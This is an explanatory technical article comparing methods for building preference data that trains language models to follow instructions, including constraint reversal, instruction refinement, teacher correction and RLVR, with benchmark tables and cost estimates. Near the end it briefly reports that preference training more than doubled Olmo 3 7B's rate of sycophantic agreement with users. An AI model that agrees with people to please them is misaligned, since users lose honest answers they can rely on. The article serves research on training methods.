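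MuSC also improved results on general requests, raising the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 3 points for Llama-3 8B and 5 for Qwen2 7B. The answers did not get noticeably longer, so there is no sign that length gave away which training response was preferred, the way it did in RLCD.

The token weights seem to have helped. Without them, HumanEval scores fell in three of four runs, by as much as 4.3 points. With them, no run scored below the untrained model. The weights concentrate training on words that depend on the dropped constraint, which may protect unrelated skills.

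FollowBench tests a wider kind of transfer for CRPL. Li and colleagues edited only constraints that a program can check, but FollowBench also covers style, content and situations, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Qwen's score rose by 4.5 points with training prompts from IFEval and by 6.6 with prompts from IFBench, while Llama's rose by 3.6 and 5.7 points, respectively.

All of these tests measure the shift only through its effects. Their results suggest that serious general harm is unlikely for models of this size trained on a few thousand to about 20,000 pairs. But an average can hide losses on the hardest constraints, which appear mostly in reverse, and none of these results reports those constraints separately.

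### Clearing up instructions before making pairs

Developers can also improve the prompts themselves. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue in *Instruction Quality Matters* that an ambiguous or incomplete instruction leads to weak pairs because few of the responses to it are good and many fail in trivial ways. A trivially bad rejected response is of little use once the model has learned to avoid it.

Their procedure works on one instruction at a time.

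1. The model in training writes two responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the instruction on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it, and explains each rating.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the instruction to fix the faults.
4. The model answers the new version, and the cycle repeats up to three times.
5. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one.

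Only about 30% of the initial responses reached the high threshold, so at least 70% of the instructions must have qualified for rewriting. The method therefore rewrote most of the dataset.

Lee and colleagues tested it on 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The figures in the table are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model.

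| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2.0: original | AlpacaEval 2.0: refined | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, DPO | 11.9% | 18.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3 8B, SimPO | 15.9% | 20.3% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 13.0% | 14.6% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 16.8% | 17.4% | 24.1% | 28.8% |

Refined instructions gave the best results in every comparison in the table, though some of the margins were small. With Llama and DPO, simply paraphrasing the instructions gave 9.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, below the 11.9% from the original instructions, so diagnosing specific faults appears to matter.

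Refinement had mixed results when the model generated new pairs in each of three rounds. In one system, it raised the MT-Bench win rate from 50.6% to 55.9%. In another, it made no difference on MT-Bench and lowered the win rate on a different test from 47.0% to 44.3%.

Refining instructions can also move training prompts away from real use, because real users will go on writing vague requests. Some refinements change the task itself; human raters found that 88.4% of the refined instructions kept its core. The gains on standard tests show that training on clearer prompts can still improve responses to unrefined ones. But training only on complete instructions doesn't teach a model to ask what a vague one means.

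A developer could use the same method to smooth out awkward reversed prompts, but would have to check both responses again after any rewording. Lee and colleagues generate new responses after every rewrite, whereas reversal fits the prompt to responses that already exist. If a rewriter changed "keep the topic vague" back to "explain the topic clearly", the chosen response would no longer follow the prompt.

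### Measuring the shift before training

A developer can measure the shift in the prompts by training a small classifier to tell edited prompts from real ones. With equal numbers of each and a separate test set, 50% accuracy means the classifier can't tell them apart. If it reaches accuracy $a$, the shares of some kind of prompt in the two sets must differ by at least $2a - 1$. At 70% accuracy, that is 40 percentage points. The two sets should cover similar topics, or the classifier will learn to tell the topics apart instead. Comparing edited prompts with their own unedited versions separates the effect of the edits from the artificiality of the original data.

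The prompts that the classifier identifies most confidently are worth reading, because they may share a wording problem that can be fixed, such as "is strictly forbidden" where a person would write "please avoid".

For the responses, the developer can compare probabilities under the prompt that produced a response, $x_{\text{gen}}$, and the training prompt, $x_{\text{train}}$:

$$D(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{gen}}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{train}}).$$

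The average of $D$ over unfiltered samples from the reference model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. DPO already computes the second term, so the check takes at most one more pass over each response. Small differences per token add up, so if $D$ averages 0.05 per token, a 100-token reply is about 150 times less likely under the training prompt than under the prompt that produced it.

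$D$ should not be reduced all the way to zero. In MuSC, a rejected response that is equally likely under both prompts probably shows no effect of the dropped constraint, so the model may learn nothing from the pair. A much larger $D$ for rejected responses than for chosen ones is a warning sign, since the model can then recognize the rejected responses by their oddness.

Giveaways are easier to find. A developer can count how often the chosen response is the longer one, then train a classifier to pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt. If every pair also appears with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, the classifier can't beat 50%. Without the swapped pairs, a developer should expect a high score if the data teach harmlessness, because it is visible in the response alone. A high score is more suspicious if the data are supposed to teach a model to read its instructions.

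### Limiting the shift

RPO's prompts would be more natural if the developer deleted, rather than reversed, any constraint that both responses break. This would leave the gap between the responses unchanged. In the parcel example, neither prompt would then ask for emoji. With eight constraints and a 72% success rate, the average number of reversals per prompt would fall from 2.2 to 1.6. The reduction would be greatest for the hardest constraints, which both responses usually break.

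A developer can also cap the number of reversals. In the same example, a limit of two would keep about 60% of prompts under the original procedure, and a limit of three would keep 84%. Discarding prompts that exceed the cap removes long and difficult instructions first, so it is better to delete their surplus constraints.

Another safeguard is to mix in pairs that keep their original prompts. Huang and colleagues found that five unedited samples gave a pair with a dominating chosen response 63% of the time. Such a pair needs no reversal, although the chosen response may still break constraints that the rejected one also breaks. The best proportion of these pairs is unknown, so a developer could try making them a quarter of the training set, then half, and compare the results on real prompts.

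Filters can upset the balance between the two directions of an edit. If a cap removes one of two exchanged pairs, accidental differences between the responses no longer cancel out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *EAVer* with a fact-checking model. The model splits a long answer into claims, searches for evidence and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. It accepted too many false claims, but a model trained only on corrections from "supported" to "unsupported" could satisfy every pair by rejecting everything.

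Zheng and colleagues therefore used 405 corrections in that direction and 389 in the other. The two responses in each pair differ only in the corrected verdicts, and the DPO loss includes only the verdict words. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of unsupported claims that the model accepted fell from 38.5% to 34.2%, and a score that gives both verdicts equal weight rose slightly, from 71.8 to 72.3. They did not report a run with corrections in only one direction, so the value of the balance remains untested. Although they changed verdicts rather than instructions, the same logic applies to edited prompts. For each type of constraint, a developer can count the pairs that reward following it and those that reward following its opposite, and keep or drop exchanged pairs together.

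The final check is a test on real prompts that no model has edited. It should report accuracy on each type of constraint separately, along with how often that type was reversed in training. If accuracy falls mainly on the types that were usually reversed, the edits are the likely cause. The test should also include requests without constraints, to show whether the model has started adding emoji or writing longer answers unasked.

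If training fixes 50 failures and causes 30 new ones across 1,000 prompts, the net gain of 20 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{50+30} \approx 9$, so it is probably real, but a net gain of 5 could easily be chance.

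## Comparing cost and results with other ways of building training data

Developers who need better training data can sample more responses, correct the ones they have, or do without preference pairs and use reinforcement learning. Editing prompts is worthwhile only if it costs less than these alternatives or works better.

### What five samples yield

Huang and colleagues tested how often five samples give a usable pair. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct five times on each of 5,000 queries, then compared three options: using the samples as they were, having GPT-4o-mini refine the best one, and reversing constraints.

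| Result | Unchanged samples | Best sample refined | Constraints reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair with different total scores | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| A pair whose chosen response dominates | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| A perfect chosen response, fewer than five constraints | 59% | 81% | 100% |
| A perfect chosen response, five or more constraints | 23% | 28% | 100% |

Refinement worked well on short instructions but added only 5 points on long ones, where perfect responses are scarcest.

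Unlike the figures in the other columns, the 100% in the last column holds by construction. An edited prompt contains only constraints that the judge believes the response met, so the judge must count the response as perfect. The figure therefore hides any wrong verdicts or faulty opposites. Reversal also can't produce a pair when all five responses get the same verdict on every constraint, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. This must happen on some easy queries, so presumably they were left out of the test or the result was rounded up.

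Dominance is the fairer basis for comparison, because a pair won't teach the model to prefer the worse response if the chosen response dominates the rejected one. By that measure, reversal produces usable pairs for about 1.6 times as many queries as unchanged samples do.

### The costs that remain

Reversing constraints reduces the sampling needed but not the judging. Judging five responses against eight constraints takes 40 verdicts, whether a developer reverses constraints or looks for a dominating pair among unchanged samples. Reversal also adds one request to a language model to write the opposites of all eight constraints.

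Five responses form at most 10 response pairs, and each can give two preference pairs, one in each direction, for a maximum of 20. In general, $n$ responses and $k$ constraints need $nk$ verdicts and give at most $n(n-1)$ preference pairs, so the cost per pair is at least

$$\frac{nk}{n(n-1)} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

verdicts. That is two verdicts per pair in this example.

The 20 pairs contain only five different responses, though, so a model learns less from them than from 20 pairs built from separate instructions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested this kind of reuse by recombining four responses to each prompt. This expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, but average performance did not improve. Reuse may work somewhat better with reversal, because reversal gives each chosen response its own prompt, while the Tulu 3 test kept the same prompts.

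RPO's training conversations had 11,894 user turns. Sampling five responses for each turn would produce about 59,000 responses, and judging each response against 6 to 12 constraints would require between 360,000 and 710,000 verdicts. The judge can give all the verdicts on one response in a single call, and programs can check measurable constraints with very little compute.

### RPO against DPO and KTO

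Huang and colleagues compared RPO with DPO and KTO on four base models. The table gives average scores on SysBench and Multi-IF. The SysBench average combines the share of constraints satisfied, the share of instructions followed completely, and a score for following every constraint over consecutive turns.

| Base model | Test | No training | DPO | KTO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | SysBench | 52.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 67.1 |
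| Llama-3.1 8B | Multi-IF | 66.6 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | SysBench | 63.9 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Multi-IF | 75.6 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SysBench | 53.6 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multi-IF | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | SysBench | 66.6 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multi-IF | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 78.4 |

RPO came first in all eight comparisons. Its lead over DPO on SysBench ranged from 1.1 points for the larger Qwen model to 7.2 for the larger Llama, and model size had no consistent effect. On Multi-IF, DPO changed scores by less than a point, while RPO raised them by about 3 points for every model. Multi-IF resembles the training data less than SysBench does, since SysBench and the training data both use system messages in multi-turn conversations.

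RPO had more pairs to learn from in these runs. The paper gives the original dataset sizes as 5,000 pairs for RPO and 20,000 for DPO, but this appears to be the wrong way round. It goes on to say that the researchers reduced RPO's data and enlarged DPO's, and the scores in the main comparison match those for 20,000 RPO pairs and 5,000 DPO pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1 8B on equal amounts, with these SysBench averages:

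| Preference pairs | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| 15,000 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| 20,000 | 62.5 | 67.1 |

RPO led by 2 to 5 points at every dataset size, and it scored higher with 5,000 pairs than DPO did with 20,000, so the quantity of data does not explain the advantage. More data did not reliably help either method. RPO's score fell and then rose as the dataset grew, which suggests that differences of a point or two could be chance.

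KTO used prompts with constraints deleted, but it also used a different loss and had no margin, so the comparison with KTO does not show whether reversing constraints works better than deleting them.

Removing RPO's margin makes the comparison a little closer. With Llama-3.1 8B, RPO scored 65.5 on SysBench, still above KTO's 63.3, but its 68.1 on Multi-IF was below KTO's 68.8. With Qwen2.5 7B, RPO stayed ahead of KTO on both benchmarks. A cleaner test would be to train with DPO on the same response pairs twice, once with the broken constraints reversed and once with them deleted, but Huang and colleagues did not run one.

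### Editing the response instead of the prompt

A developer can also keep the prompt and correct the response. For Llama 3, Meta had human annotators improve the preferred response to some prompts, which gave three responses ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected. Human editing is expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model to make the edits.

*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used a student model, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, to answer 1,467 instructions, most with three to five constraints that a program could check. Scripts found the constraints that each response broke, and a teacher model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fixed the violations one at a time. The final version became the chosen response, and the original and every intermediate version became rejected responses. A response that broke three constraints therefore gave three preference pairs.

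Of the student's responses, 6.4% satisfied every constraint. Correction raised this to 35.0%, compared with 21.5% when the teacher answered from scratch. Repairing a draft one fault at a time was evidently easier than satisfying every constraint at once, but about two thirds of the chosen responses still broke at least one. Correcting one constraint can also break another that an intermediate version satisfied. Pairing that version with the final one may then train the model to prefer breaking the constraint. Current models would probably correct more of the faults, but the developer still has to check the final version on every constraint.

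One clear advantage of correction over reversal is that it can teach a constraint the model almost never satisfies, provided that the teacher can satisfy it. If a reply about the late parcel has 230 words and the limit is 200, correction produces a shorter reply to the shop's actual request, while reversal produces a prompt that asks for a long reply.

Having the teacher correct responses requires generating more text. In the earlier example with eight constraints, the teacher would have to rewrite a typical response about twice. The corrected text may also sound like the teacher, which creates the same shortcut as pairing DeepSeek's responses with the model's own.

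### CRPL against sampling and correction

Li and colleagues compared CRPL with several of these alternatives, using 12,000 training examples for each. They also included AutoIF, in which a language model writes both the instructions and the programs that check the responses, and SPAR, the self-correction method mentioned earlier. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each model followed completely. Every row except the first used DPO, and the last two used a version of it that samples new responses from the model being trained.

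| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B: IFBench | Qwen2.5 7B: FollowBench | Llama-3.1 8B: IFEval | Llama-3.1 8B: IFBench | Llama-3.1 8B: FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 81.5 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| Teacher correction (He and colleagues' data) | 74.1 | 27.6 | 51.6 | 76.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 84.3 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
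| CRPL, IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
| CRPL, IFBench prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |
| SPAR, own responses | 72.2 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 79.9 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
| CRPL, IFEval prompts, own responses | 76.9 | 33.3 | 53.2 | 85.8 | 27.6 | 52.5 |

The 90.7% on IFEval overstates CRPL's advantage, because that model was trained on other instructions from the same benchmark. Results are more informative when the training prompts come from a different benchmark. With IFBench training prompts, CRPL still beat the best alternative on IFEval by 6.5 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Llama. With IFEval training prompts, it beat AutoIF on IFBench by only 0.7 points for either model, about two of the test's 294 instructions. Its lead on FollowBench was 3 to 6 points.

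CRPL's main runs used DeepSeek's responses. When the models wrote their own responses, CRPL tied with SPAR on IFBench but did much better on FollowBench. In those runs, DeepSeek still edited the instructions and wrote the checking programs.

The method may also help newer models less. After training on IFEval prompts, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score went from 89.4% to 89.1%, while its IFBench score rose from 25.6% to 29.6%. Li and colleagues did not test RPO or IOPO, so their results do not show which way of editing prompts works best.

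Li and colleagues included two published models from *VerIF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning with both programs and a language model as checkers. The better one followed 85.0% of the instructions in IFEval, 23.6% in IFBench and 53.4% in FollowBench. But these models started from different base models and used different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

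### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preference pairs. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful responses more likely and the failures less likely. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training signal for response $y_i$ depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. In the simplified form that *Olmo 3* (2025), another report from the Allen Institute, describes, the signal for a group of $G$ responses is

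$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j).$$

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise, and two of eight responses succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

RLVR therefore has the same shortage of perfect responses as ordinary preference pairs. With a success rate of 7%, a group of eight independent samples would contain no success about 55% of the time. But unlike a fixed set of preference pairs, RLVR uses new responses that the model writes during training, so successes become more common as it improves. Models also have room to improve without learning new skills. According to *VerIF*, two models' success rates on IFEval were more than 20% higher when they had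 64 attempts at each instruction instead of one.

In direct comparisons, RLVR has usually beaten ordinary preference pairs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compared the two using the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. Starting from a fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model, GRPO (RLVR) reached 28.6% on IFBench and DPO (preference pairs) reached 25.2%. When the model had already been through preference training, the scores were closer, at 30.6% and 29.3%. According to the paper, pairs are difficult to form because most models succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones.

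*IFDECORATOR* (2025) reports that DPO and two other methods barely changed IFEval scores, even with 64 samples per instruction, which took more computation than sampling for RLVR did. Few instructions produced both the successes and the failures that DPO needs.

The preference pairs in these experiments all used the original prompts, so the results do not show that RLVR outperforms training on edited prompts. DPO was limited by a shortage of usable pairs, a problem that reversal was designed to solve. A comparison of RPO and RLVR on the same instructions would be more useful, but none of these papers includes one.

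Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in their replay method, which gives the model some successes to learn from even when all its responses to the full instruction have failed.

RLVR uses most of its computation to generate responses during training. Generation took about five times as much computation as updating the model for the 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7B model. After several improvements, one pass through the 7B model's data took five machines seven days, or about 6,700 GPU-hours with eight GPUs per machine. Preference training for Tülu 3 8B took ten hours on eight GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. These totals aren't directly comparable, since Olmo's run also covered mathematics and programming and its responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, while Tülu's total leaves out writing and judging the responses. But the difference is large enough to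 matter to a small team.

### What developers of open models do

At least one widely used open model, Tülu 3 8B, was trained partly on edited prompts. Its developers used GPT-4o to relax one constraint in each instruction, intending that a response to the new version would no longer satisfy the original. They then used that response as the rejected one for the original instruction, much as in MuSC. They made 19,890 such pairs, about 7% of the model's preference data.

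The edited-prompt pairs clearly improved IFEval scores but slightly lowered average performance. The developers also tried a conventional method, adding constraints to existing instructions and keeping only pairs whose chosen response passed a programmatic check. This left about 26,000 of more than 66,000 pairs, and training on them raised the IFEval score by only 1 point. The 70B model's final data did not include the edited-prompt pairs.

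For much of their preference data, the Olmo 3 developers had Qwen3 32B write the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected one, both from the same prompt. For Olmo 3's non-reasoning models, called Instruct, they also used pairs that a GPT model judged. The report does not mention fitting prompts to responses when it describes the preference data. The two Qwen models wrote new responses even for the prompts reused from Tülu 3's constraint data.

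The developers used this large difference in quality because updating their earlier method with better response models and a better judge had not produced better pairs than the old data. The update probably failed because nearly all the responses were good. This problem affects any method that relies on ordinary samples differing in quality, and it will become more common as models improve.

The table shows Olmo 3's instruction-following scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). The Think models reason at length before answering.

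| Model | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: DPO | IFEval: RL | IFBench: SFT | IFBench: DPO | IFBench: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

Preference training lowered the Think models' scores on both IFEval and IFBench, although it improved their mathematics and programming. A response can be better overall without following constraints better, so these pairs gave little direct practice at following them. Reinforcement learning supplied that practice, with about 30,000 prompts for the Think models and 38,000 for the Instruct models. A response earned a reward only if it satisfied every constraint. Continuing to train the 32B Think model raised its scores to 93.8% on IFEval and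 68.1% on IFBench.

When the developers used reinforcement learning on constraints alone, IFEval scores rose but general chat scores fell. Mixing in other tasks prevented that drop.

Training on pairs from a strong and a weak model also has side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing to please the user) more than doubled after preference training. The rise was smaller when the model trained only on the GPT-judged pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's pairs for a model that activates only some of its parts for each token. Accuracy fell at first, and preference training helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work among those parts.

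Less is known about the largest open models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among systems trained with rubrics or similar criteria, which for GLM-5 include instruction following. The survey notes that developers often document such practices only in part, so it is unclear whether any of them also edit prompts.

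### When each approach suits

RLVR is the natural first choice when programs can check most of the constraints and the developer has enough compute to generate responses throughout training. It works best when the model already succeeds sometimes. If every response in a group fails, the developer can start with shorter instructions or replay some of the failures.

Reversal suits a developer who already has several responses to each prompt and knows which constraints each response meets, perhaps from an earlier attempt at rejection sampling. It then takes little extra work and makes use of prompts that would otherwise be discarded. It also suits teams that can run DPO but not a large reinforcement learning system. If many of the reversed constraints would make strange requests, deleting the constraints is a reasonable alternative.

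If the model almost never satisfies a constraint, it is better to have a stronger model correct its responses, as long as the developer checks the corrections. If no available model can satisfy the constraint, people have to write the examples.

Swapped instructions and CRPL need a model that can write good responses to both versions of a prompt. They suit developers who have such a model and want training prompts that look like real requests. Dropping or relaxing a constraint is simpler and needs no judge, so it is an inexpensive way to add some constraint-following examples to a larger preference dataset, as Tülu 3's developers did.

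Developers need none of these methods if five samples nearly always include both a perfect response and a flawed one. Ordinary pairs are then already clean, and the prompts can stay as users wrote them.
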